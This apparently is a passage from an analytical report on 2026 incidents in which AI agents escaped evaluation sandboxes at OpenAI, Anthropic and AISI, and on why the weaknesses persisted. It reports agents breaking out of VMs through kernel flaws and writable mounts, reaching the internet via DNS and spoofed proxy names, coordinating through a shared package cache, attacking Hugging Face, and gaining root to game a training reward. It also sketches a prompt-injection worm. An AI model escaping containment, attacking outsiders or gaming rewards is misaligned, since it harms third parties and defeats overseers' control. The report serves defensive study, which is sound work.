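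Microsoft faced a similar choice with Azure SRE Agent, which helps to run cloud services. Jaloza (2026) explains in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that human review limited the agent's autonomy, while standing credentials, which stay valid between tasks, increased the risk. Microsoft therefore moved control out of the model and into the software around it.

Anthropic also reports two drawbacks of using a virtual machine in Cowork. In the first version, the agent's own program ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved that program outside and left only code execution inside. Corporate customers then found that their endpoint-detection software, which watches computers for signs of attack, could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic offers them event logs after the fact, but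 concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

A firm boundary can also reduce the number of actions users have to approve. Claude Code used to ask permission before most actions, and users approved about 93% of the requests, which suggests that many users had stopped reading them. After Anthropic added a sandbox that restricts file access and blocks network access by default, the number of requests fell by 84%.

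The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice along these lines on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal guidance will replace it. According to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*, the NCSC tells organisations to decide how much autonomy a system needs and not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* adds that organisations should be able to halt an agent quickly.

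NVIDIA's red team considers it mandatory to block outbound network traffic except to known-good locations. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the NCSC and agencies in three other countries suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all.

### Checking the sandbox before a run

Even a careful configuration file can leave a sandbox poorly isolated, because defaults and host settings also affect isolation. Anthropic acknowledged on 31 August 2026 that it had largely relied on the configuration of its evaluation environments as a single layer of defence. It now asks outside evaluators to verify isolation before every evaluation.

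A static review takes the least effort of any check. A person or script examines the settings of a running container, not just the file its author wrote, and rejects privileged flags, mounted sockets, added capabilities and unexpected host paths. A script can do this after every change, but it cannot show whether the firewall works or what someone could do with a password left in the image.

The operator has to test the network from inside the sandbox, both as the agent's user and as root. The test should try outside addresses by domain name and by IP address, over both IPv4 and IPv6. It should also try the cloud metadata service, neighbouring sandboxes and any proxy that might fetch a page on request. It should include one connection that is expected to succeed, because otherwise a broken test program could make the network look closed. In a hacking exercise, the operator should repeat the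 test from each target machine, because agents in two of Anthropic's incidents got out through the targets.

DNS lookups need to be tested separately from web access. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) mentions that in September OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS to reach a remote chatbot. A test that only tried to open web pages would have missed that route.

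Anthropic then wants the model under test to attack the sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. Using the same model makes sense because the sandbox will have to contain it. The second sandbox should not be a copy of the first, because the same mistake would let the model escape both.

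A failed escape attempt is weaker evidence about a container's security than a successful one, because the model may have refused, as GPT-5.2 often did in SandboxEscapeBench, or given up early. Anthropic advises testing at length because an evaluation may run hundreds or thousands of times, and each run gives the model another chance to escape.

The last check, which Anthropic also asks for, is that the task can be solved, since an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere for a solution. The operator can run a script that carries out a known solution in the finished sandbox, and make sure that the targets stay up for as long as the longest run. Hardening makes this check more important because it can remove something the task needs. If the author of the invented evaluation closes the network and forgets to include a library that the repair needs, all 500 agents will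 have a reason to look for a way out.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic's August rules cover organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and the API key must stay outside it. An evaluator who needs internet access must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope. Every prompt must state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Evaluators must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and traffic live, and end any run that breaks these limits.

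Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally. It also moved its riskiest hacking evaluations to stronger isolation and now has unreleased models attack its virtualisation software. It searched recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found several misconfigurations that the models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

A wider security effort that Anthropic began in April 2026 gives some idea of the work involved. The company set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, retired shared internal services, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its product teams paused most new features. Not all of this work concerned sandboxes, but closing a network that many teams already use takes far longer than adding a line to one container's configuration.

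After incidents at two of its outside testers, OpenAI (2026) promised in August to review how it agrees with such partners on isolation, credential handling, monitoring and stop conditions. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's long-term goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that the aviation and nuclear power industries use.

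*Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes how the company moved frontier training and evaluation into offline environments with several layers of isolation. OpenAI then used a large amount of computing power to have its strongest models attack those environments. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had suffered the same kinds of isolation failure in July, but this time its own testers were looking for them.

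OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes this containment as the first of three stages. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely before and during use by staff, and adds further protections against misuse for public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if OpenAI's monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

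Thirty-five seconds is fast, but it is measured from when someone gives the order to stop. In AISI's July incident, the alert came three days after the agents' activity began. The automatic stop therefore matters more, provided it detects the route the agent used.

### The same agent against weaker and stronger sandboxes

The best direct comparison comes from a small experiment in August. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how an engineer at the security firm asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine and read a flag on the host. Each time the model succeeded, the engineer strengthened the setup.

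| Setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine (QEMU with KVM, the standard Linux combination) | The agent wrote an exploit for a recently disclosed kernel flaw; it crashed the host but did not get the flag |
| The same, with the distribution's kernel updates | Escape through two flaws in a networking library, one of them fixed upstream but never labelled a security problem |
| QEMU and its networking library rebuilt from the latest source, with few features | Escape through three zero-days and one kernel flaw whose fix had not reached the distribution |
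| Firecracker | The agent crashed the machine through kernel flaws already fixed upstream, but did not escape |

Trail of Bits counts the crash in the first row as an escape. It was a serious failure, but the agent never got control. The firm concludes that an ordinary virtual machine can no longer be assumed to contain a capable agent, and the third row supports that conclusion.

In the experiment, hardening also blocked two routes of attack, though the agent could still look for others. The agent found a flaw in QEMU's display code but could not use it because the virtual machine ran without a display. It found a way to overwrite files through the host's printing service, but AppArmor blocked the paths it needed.

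However, this test used only one engineer's machine, and the conditions favoured the agent. The agent's program ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there, so the agent may have learned things that a confined one could not. The engineer had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, although the final exploit did not depend on that. Someone also restarted the host after each crash, which an attacker could not count on. The Firecracker result is encouraging, but the attempt was limited, and Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time.

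The search for zero-days lasted about 12 hours, so the rebuilt virtual machine would have passed a one-hour escape test run before the evaluation.

Edera sells a product that runs each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine. Its team tried 14 of the 18 SandboxEscapeBench scenarios on a live cluster and assessed the other four on paper. Edera's report, *Container Escape Benchmark*, counts 16 scenarios as blocked and one as mitigated. In the remaining scenario, the pod mounted the host's disk, and the team could read the host's password hashes and change its scheduled jobs.

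The live test used a deliberately insecure configuration: a privileged pod with every capability, a request for the host's process namespace and the whole host disk mounted. The capabilities worked but changed only the zone's own kernel. The request for the host's processes had no effect, and the zone would not start with the host's network. The separate kernel neutralised several misconfigurations, but the host path mount still reached the host's disk. Edera says it isolates "the workload, not the configuration that created it."

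Edera's headline comparison, "LLMs Escaped Docker 18 times. Zero Escapes on Edera", is much less reliable because it compares agents' results on Docker with attempts by Edera's own staff. It also overstates the Docker results, since neither of the two models Edera names solved any of the benchmark's five hardest tasks.

Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 root in a privileged zone, the product's architecture documents and access to staff who answered its questions, and prohibited only host path mounts. The agent worked for days and did not escape. This is useful evidence about one model, but Edera did not repeat the test with the same agent on a weaker system, and stronger models have appeared since.

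### The July virtual-machine escape

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Claude Cowork could leave its virtual machine and read files across a user's Mac. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes two steps, neither of which needed a flaw in the hypervisor. The agent first exploited a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel to become root there. As root, it could then use a writable mount of the Mac's file system to reach SSH keys and cloud credentials outside the folder that the user had shared.

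This was a demonstration that the researchers started with a short message, not something Claude did during ordinary work. They estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed.

SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* calls the flaw a zero-day, but also reports that Linux developers fixed it in mid-June, before the researchers disclosed their finding on 23 July. By then the flaw was known, and updating the guest kernel would have removed it.

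Which folders the host shares matters more than how the setup is described. Anthropic had written that only the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder were mounted, and that nothing else on the host was visible. If Accomplish AI is right, that was true for the ordinary user in the guest but not for root. If the Mac had shared only those folders, root access would have exposed nothing else on the host, even with a genuine zero-day.

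Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a direct fix. A later version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem for most users. People who still run it locally have to restrict the shared files themselves.

Trail of Bits' third setup is therefore the better test of what correct configuration can do. The agent found new flaws in the programs that formed the boundary, and checking the settings would not have revealed them to the operator. OpenAI's agents likewise found new flaws in Artifactory. Configuration can still reduce the code an agent can attack and leave it little to steal or contact if it gets through. Trail of Bits also recommends faster updates, shorter runs and a fresh environment each time. Its engineer had chosen an older Linux distribution for stability, but fixes arrived late, which left flaws the agent could use.

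### Green's worm

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community has treated this year's incidents largely as an alignment crisis, and they look for a middle ground between that community and the cybersecurity community. Green says he is mostly assessing other people's arguments too, but he raises a problem that concerns both fields.

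In a passage that Willison quotes, Green notes that OpenAI's agents left instructions in their shared package cache that changed what other agents did. He says this could be combined with prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads takes control of what it does. If the hijacked agent passes the text to another agent, the result is a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. Green adds that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will propagate such text, but that nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild.

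An evaluator can close this channel by removing the shared cache. Green is more worried about personal assistants, for which the equivalent channels are email, Slack and shared documents. Assistants need to read and send messages to be of much use, so even a perfect sandbox around each one would let those messages through.

How far a worm could spread depends on how often its text hijacks the agents that receive it. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark, as did 5–6% of attacks that could adapt over 100 attempts. At 0.1%, a hijacked agent would have to send the text to more than 1,000 others, on average, for the worm to keep spreading. At 5%, it would need to reach only about 20, but it would have to keep adapting its message to each one. An assistant with access to a company's whole address book could reach either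 number, so limiting how many messages it may send without approval would slow a worm even where the sandbox could not.

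## Why evaluation infrastructure keeps shipping with these weaknesses

Most of the misconfigurations that agents exploited in 2026 had well-known fixes. Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a container can reach the internet, and security engineers had warned against shared credentials for decades. The companies involved also had security teams. The weaknesses survived mostly for organisational reasons, and most of the evidence for this comes from the companies' own post-mortems.

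### Access that tasks need

A fully isolated agent can do little of the work that developers want to measure. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's research sandboxes gave agents a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, while separate controls limited the network. Some workloads were meant to have no internet or tools, and others needed limited browsing or packages. The package server, Artifactory, was partly a security measure and also made installation more reliable.

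Agents browsed the web through another shared service, WebCache, which fetched content under central rules. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache and Hugging Face tokens that users had exposed by mistake to build a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. The relay was working within an hour of their first upload. OpenAI found no evidence that this contributed to the July attack, but by the end of May agents had turned both approved services into routes to the wider internet.

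Irregular, the company that built the exercises in Anthropic's four incidents, believes models need internet access for a full test of their hacking skills (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). AISI gave its agents internet access for a similar reason.

That is a reason to open a network on purpose, but it does not explain Anthropic's incidents, because Anthropic had meant those exercises to be offline. It also does not explain why OpenAI's package server could contact far more than package registries. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes, which suggests that the tasks needed it less than OpenAI had originally assumed. The access still had some value, since OpenAI reports that its security work after the attack brought significant costs and delays to its research.

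### Sandboxes for code that isn't looking for a way out

OpenAI designed its network controls to stop unauthorised outbound traffic, block prohibited destinations and show which model had made a connection. OpenAI writes that these controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. It apparently did not anticipate an agent that would spend days attacking the package server.

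Anthropic made a related mistake about its hacking exercises. In July, it observed that an exercise containing only fictional companies can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real. Anyone who judges risk this way is counting what an intruder could steal from the sandbox but not what the agent could do to everyone else. Anthropic also ran the exercises on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data, which protected Anthropic well but did not protect the companies whose systems Claude broke into.

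Both companies had also switched off their filters against hacking because the filters would have spoiled the tests, so they relied more heavily on the sandbox. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

Monitoring, by contrast, does not make an agent less capable. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it expanded them after studying the incident.

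Not everyone at these companies had an outdated view of the threat. Anthropic's security team concluded in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and started a company-wide security drive. The drive covered access to model weights and customer data, among many other things. Anthropic wrote in August that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For most evaluations, the company had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

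### Two companies and one network setting

Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was offline, but whether this was true depended on the environments, which Irregular built. The two companies misunderstood each other about the network, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the resulting internet access as "unintentionally made available".

Irregular blamed "human oversight" in its post-mortem, according to Johnson. That is probably accurate, but configuration mistakes are common, and it doesn't explain why this one lasted from January to July. Anthropic lists several checks that could have caught it: testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the runs live, and reading more of the transcripts or network logs. Either company could have done these checks. When two organisations can both do a check, each may assume that the other has done it.

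Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible rule for any company that hires an evaluator. It is less consistent in its August post, where it describes the incidents as partly "a failure of operational security" but also says that its internal security posture did not contribute, because the environment belonged to a third party. That may be true of the systems Anthropic ran itself, but it also chose the partner, wrote the prompts and supplied models without their usual filters.

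Divided responsibility is a strong explanation for the incidents involving Irregular but a weaker one for the others. In those, a single organization controlled the parts that failed: OpenAI ran both its sandboxes and its package server, and AISI opened its own network.

### More environments than reviewers could check

Anthropic has published unusually specific figures about its quality control, but they cover training environments rather than evaluation sandboxes like those in the July incidents. A training environment combines a task, the software needed to do it and an automatic scorer. The model practises there, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Like a flaw in an evaluation sandbox, a flaw in a training environment can spoil a measurement or let an agent out, but it can also change the model.

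By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated tools reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide what to do about each one the tools flagged. Staff also found that several misconfigurations had caused some training runs to reward or penalise models for their written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

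In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included tasks models could cheat on, broken tasks and misconfigurations. Anthropic put these environments back into use only after fixing them. It gives no breakdown of the problems, so it is unclear how many of the environments, if any, had weak isolation or containers an agent could escape.

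Human reviewers sometimes dismissed an automated monitor's correct warning about an environment as a false alarm, so the flawed environment stayed in training longer. Alderson, who wrote about the difficulty of sandboxing agents months before these incidents, points out that people stop believing a system that is usually wrong. If nine warnings in ten are false, a reviewer who dismisses all of them without looking will be right 90% of the time. Adding monitors can make this worse unless their accuracy also improves.

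Anthropic had far too many runs for people to read, and this is a well-supported explanation for the flaws in its training environments. It explains less about the open network in Irregular's exercises, because a connection test is needed only once for each environment and again when someone changes it. A single test could have prevented all four of the Opus 4.7 break-ins.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

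OpenAI's staff had three warnings before the July attack and resumed the evaluations two days after the third warning. The dates and findings below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The training and evaluations continued |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for services that accept connections; responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
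| 5 July | After Artifactory went down, an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and plug-ins that could run commands | They took the server offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt the server and blocked the known flaw |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server was running with the new restrictions | They resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |

The responders correctly identified the message board on 27 June. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know that it existed or why it mattered, because the information had not reached them. The rebuild deleted the board only as a side effect, so nobody added a control to prevent another one.

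Restarting on 7 July was defensible given what those leaders understood, because they had fixed the vulnerability they knew about. But they had treated the incident as an attack on one server, when it also involved cooperation between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another.

OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff let the run continue in June. One possibility is that almost any sign of hacking looks normal during a hacking evaluation. A port sweep from ExploitGym looks like an agent doing its task, even though the same sweep from an accounting system would alarm a security team. To recognize the problem, someone has to notice that the agent is scanning the company's own network instead of its assigned target.

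Stopping that run might not have prevented the July attack, because agents had become administrators of Artifactory the day before, and the attack came from later runs that used different flaws. Investigating how separate agents had found one another would probably have helped more.

On 19 July, by contrast, an alert arrived at 12:03 UTC and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. OpenAI could stop evaluations within hours once its staff considered the problem serious. But by then, as the public broadcaster KQED points out, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own.

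OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that judge the early signals differently. The technical report says they "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter post uses "should". OpenAI also promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a run, which implies that the old rules were not clear enough. Important warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight, and OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. But the 27 June responders had found the real cause, so the problem was not only that a real warning was missed among many false ones.

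### Speed, scrutiny and California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

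California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the allegedly risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

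Some of the allegations fit OpenAI's own account better than others. The state says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. But on 27 June, staff investigated, understood much of what was happening and let the run continue. The state also says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face then helped confirm the connection.

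The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control or how many runs it searched. The California Attorney General accuses the company of refusing to provide these details and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

There is less direct evidence that commercial pressure caused the weaknesses. Anthropic admits that its environments outpaced its reviewers, and OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days after discovering a serious compromise. Both facts are consistent with a preference for speed. But both companies were also willing to slow down for problems they had recognised. Before any of its break-ins came to light, Anthropic froze its training environments for a month. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold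 after the attack.

Outside scrutiny has been limited, and the companies have largely set its terms. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates and the seven questions they would examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, although it accepted credits for using OpenAI's models, and it says the report marks any important redaction. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so it cannot confirm OpenAI's account of how staff handled the alerts. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI.

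METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting investigators next time, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. Unlike an inspector with legal powers, an investigator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be careful. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, and Anthropic says it includes an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information.

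METR wants independent investigators to also examine root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. The news site The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Disclosure has also depended heavily on the companies choosing to publish. OpenAI says it published its findings because it believes in sharing lessons, and METR worries about discouraging companies from sharing "voluntarily". OpenAI's disclosure was useful because it prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's own break-ins. If OpenAI had not published, Irregular's exercises might have stayed online longer.

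### Whether AI companies neglect ordinary security

Alderson argues that AI companies are used to judging success in percentages because they spend so much effort on training models to behave and filtering their actions. A security engineer expects the fix for a known hole to work every time. Alderson cites a post in which Anthropic's Boris Cherny wrote that the company had "largely solved the threat of prompt injection in practice". In the benchmark attached to the post, attackers with 15 attempts still succeeded against the best model 2% of the time.

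Alderson's better evidence comes from another OpenAI sandbox, since one post about prompt injection is weak evidence of how a company builds sandboxes. A proxy there blocked POST requests, the usual way to submit data to a website, on the assumption that this would stop agents from sending anything out. It also allowed every address under the domain of Microsoft's cloud storage service, without checking that the name led to Microsoft. The agents controlled that part of the lookup, so they could give any destination an allowed name. A filter that relies on information the agent can change is a weak boundary, and an ordinary security review should look for this flaw.

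Alderson goes further and says that every security professional he knows would have rejected the design, though that is easier to say after the agents have found the holes. Irregular, which specialises in testing models for security risks, missed an open network. SandboxEscapeBench contained four escape routes that its own team had overlooked. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox before agents used zero-days to get through it.

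These examples show that a single expert review is not enough, but they do not excuse skipping simple checks. A specialist might reasonably miss an unknown flaw in a package server, but testing for an open internet connection takes no special insight. Alderson also complains that neither company had promised to run hacking evaluations only on clusters with no internet access at all. Anthropic's August rules come close but still allow exceptions.

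The companies seem to have put more security effort into protecting themselves from attackers than into protecting outsiders from their agents. Anthropic's April drive and the isolation of its hacking exercises from its own systems both fit this pattern.

### Whether "misconfiguration" is a fair diagnosis

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks established security practice still decides the outcome of such incidents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he treats the OpenAI attack as mainly about containment and sees the same lessons in Anthropic's incidents. His view explains Claude's access in those incidents well, because Claude did not have to break anything to get online.

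Blaming a misconfiguration is also convenient for a developer. A wrong setting can be fixed quickly and may be partly a contractor's fault, whereas a model that knowingly attacks strangers raises doubts about the product. Anthropic relied on this explanation less in August than in July.

A company may also benefit from blaming its model, since saying the AI "acted on its own" can make the company look less careless and its technology more impressive. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". California rejects talk of "rogue" AI because the state wants to hold OpenAI responsible for decisions that people made.

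The agents' conduct still matters, because agents with the same access behaved differently. Hundreds of the agents on the July message board never joined the attack. Many had probably finished before it began, but some read about it and refused to take part, including one that wrote that it was "clearly unethical".

The two explanations are connected, because weak infrastructure can affect how a model learns to behave. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had trained while Artifactory offered both a message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI found that attempts to probe infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. In one training task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but the page had no control for this. The agent found that its browser was running as root, used that access to take over the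 machine, and changed the time. It received a reward, so training could strengthen the habit of looking for such weaknesses.

Anthropic tested a similar idea by training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Flawed environments made up a far larger share of this training than they would of normal training, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure its size in released models.

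"Misconfiguration" fairly describes the shared access that connected OpenAI's agents and how Claude reached the internet. It only partly explains the attacks, and it does not cover the zero-days. A company that fixes only the setting may still have a model that learned to exploit it.

### The causes with the strongest evidence

The most widely supported explanation is that evaluation teams relied on the sandbox as their main barrier, based on an outdated idea of what agents would try. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge versions of this, and AISI admits that it was slow to reconsider an old judgement about internet access. It also explains why one mistake could do so much damage, since few other controls were in place to stop the agents.

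The weak response to warnings has the most detailed evidence, but all of it comes from OpenAI. It probably explains how long that incident lasted and how large it grew better than how it started, since the shared server and credential existed before the first warning. Divided responsibility explains the open network in Irregular's exercises. Operators open connections because access is useful, but a regular review could still have closed or narrowed them.

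Commercial pressure may matter more than the published record suggests. The companies wrote most of that record, and an engineer can document a wrong setting much more easily than a manager's reluctance to delay a model. If OpenAI has to hand over internal messages in California's lawsuit, they could show whether anyone wanted to stop the runs and why the runs continued.
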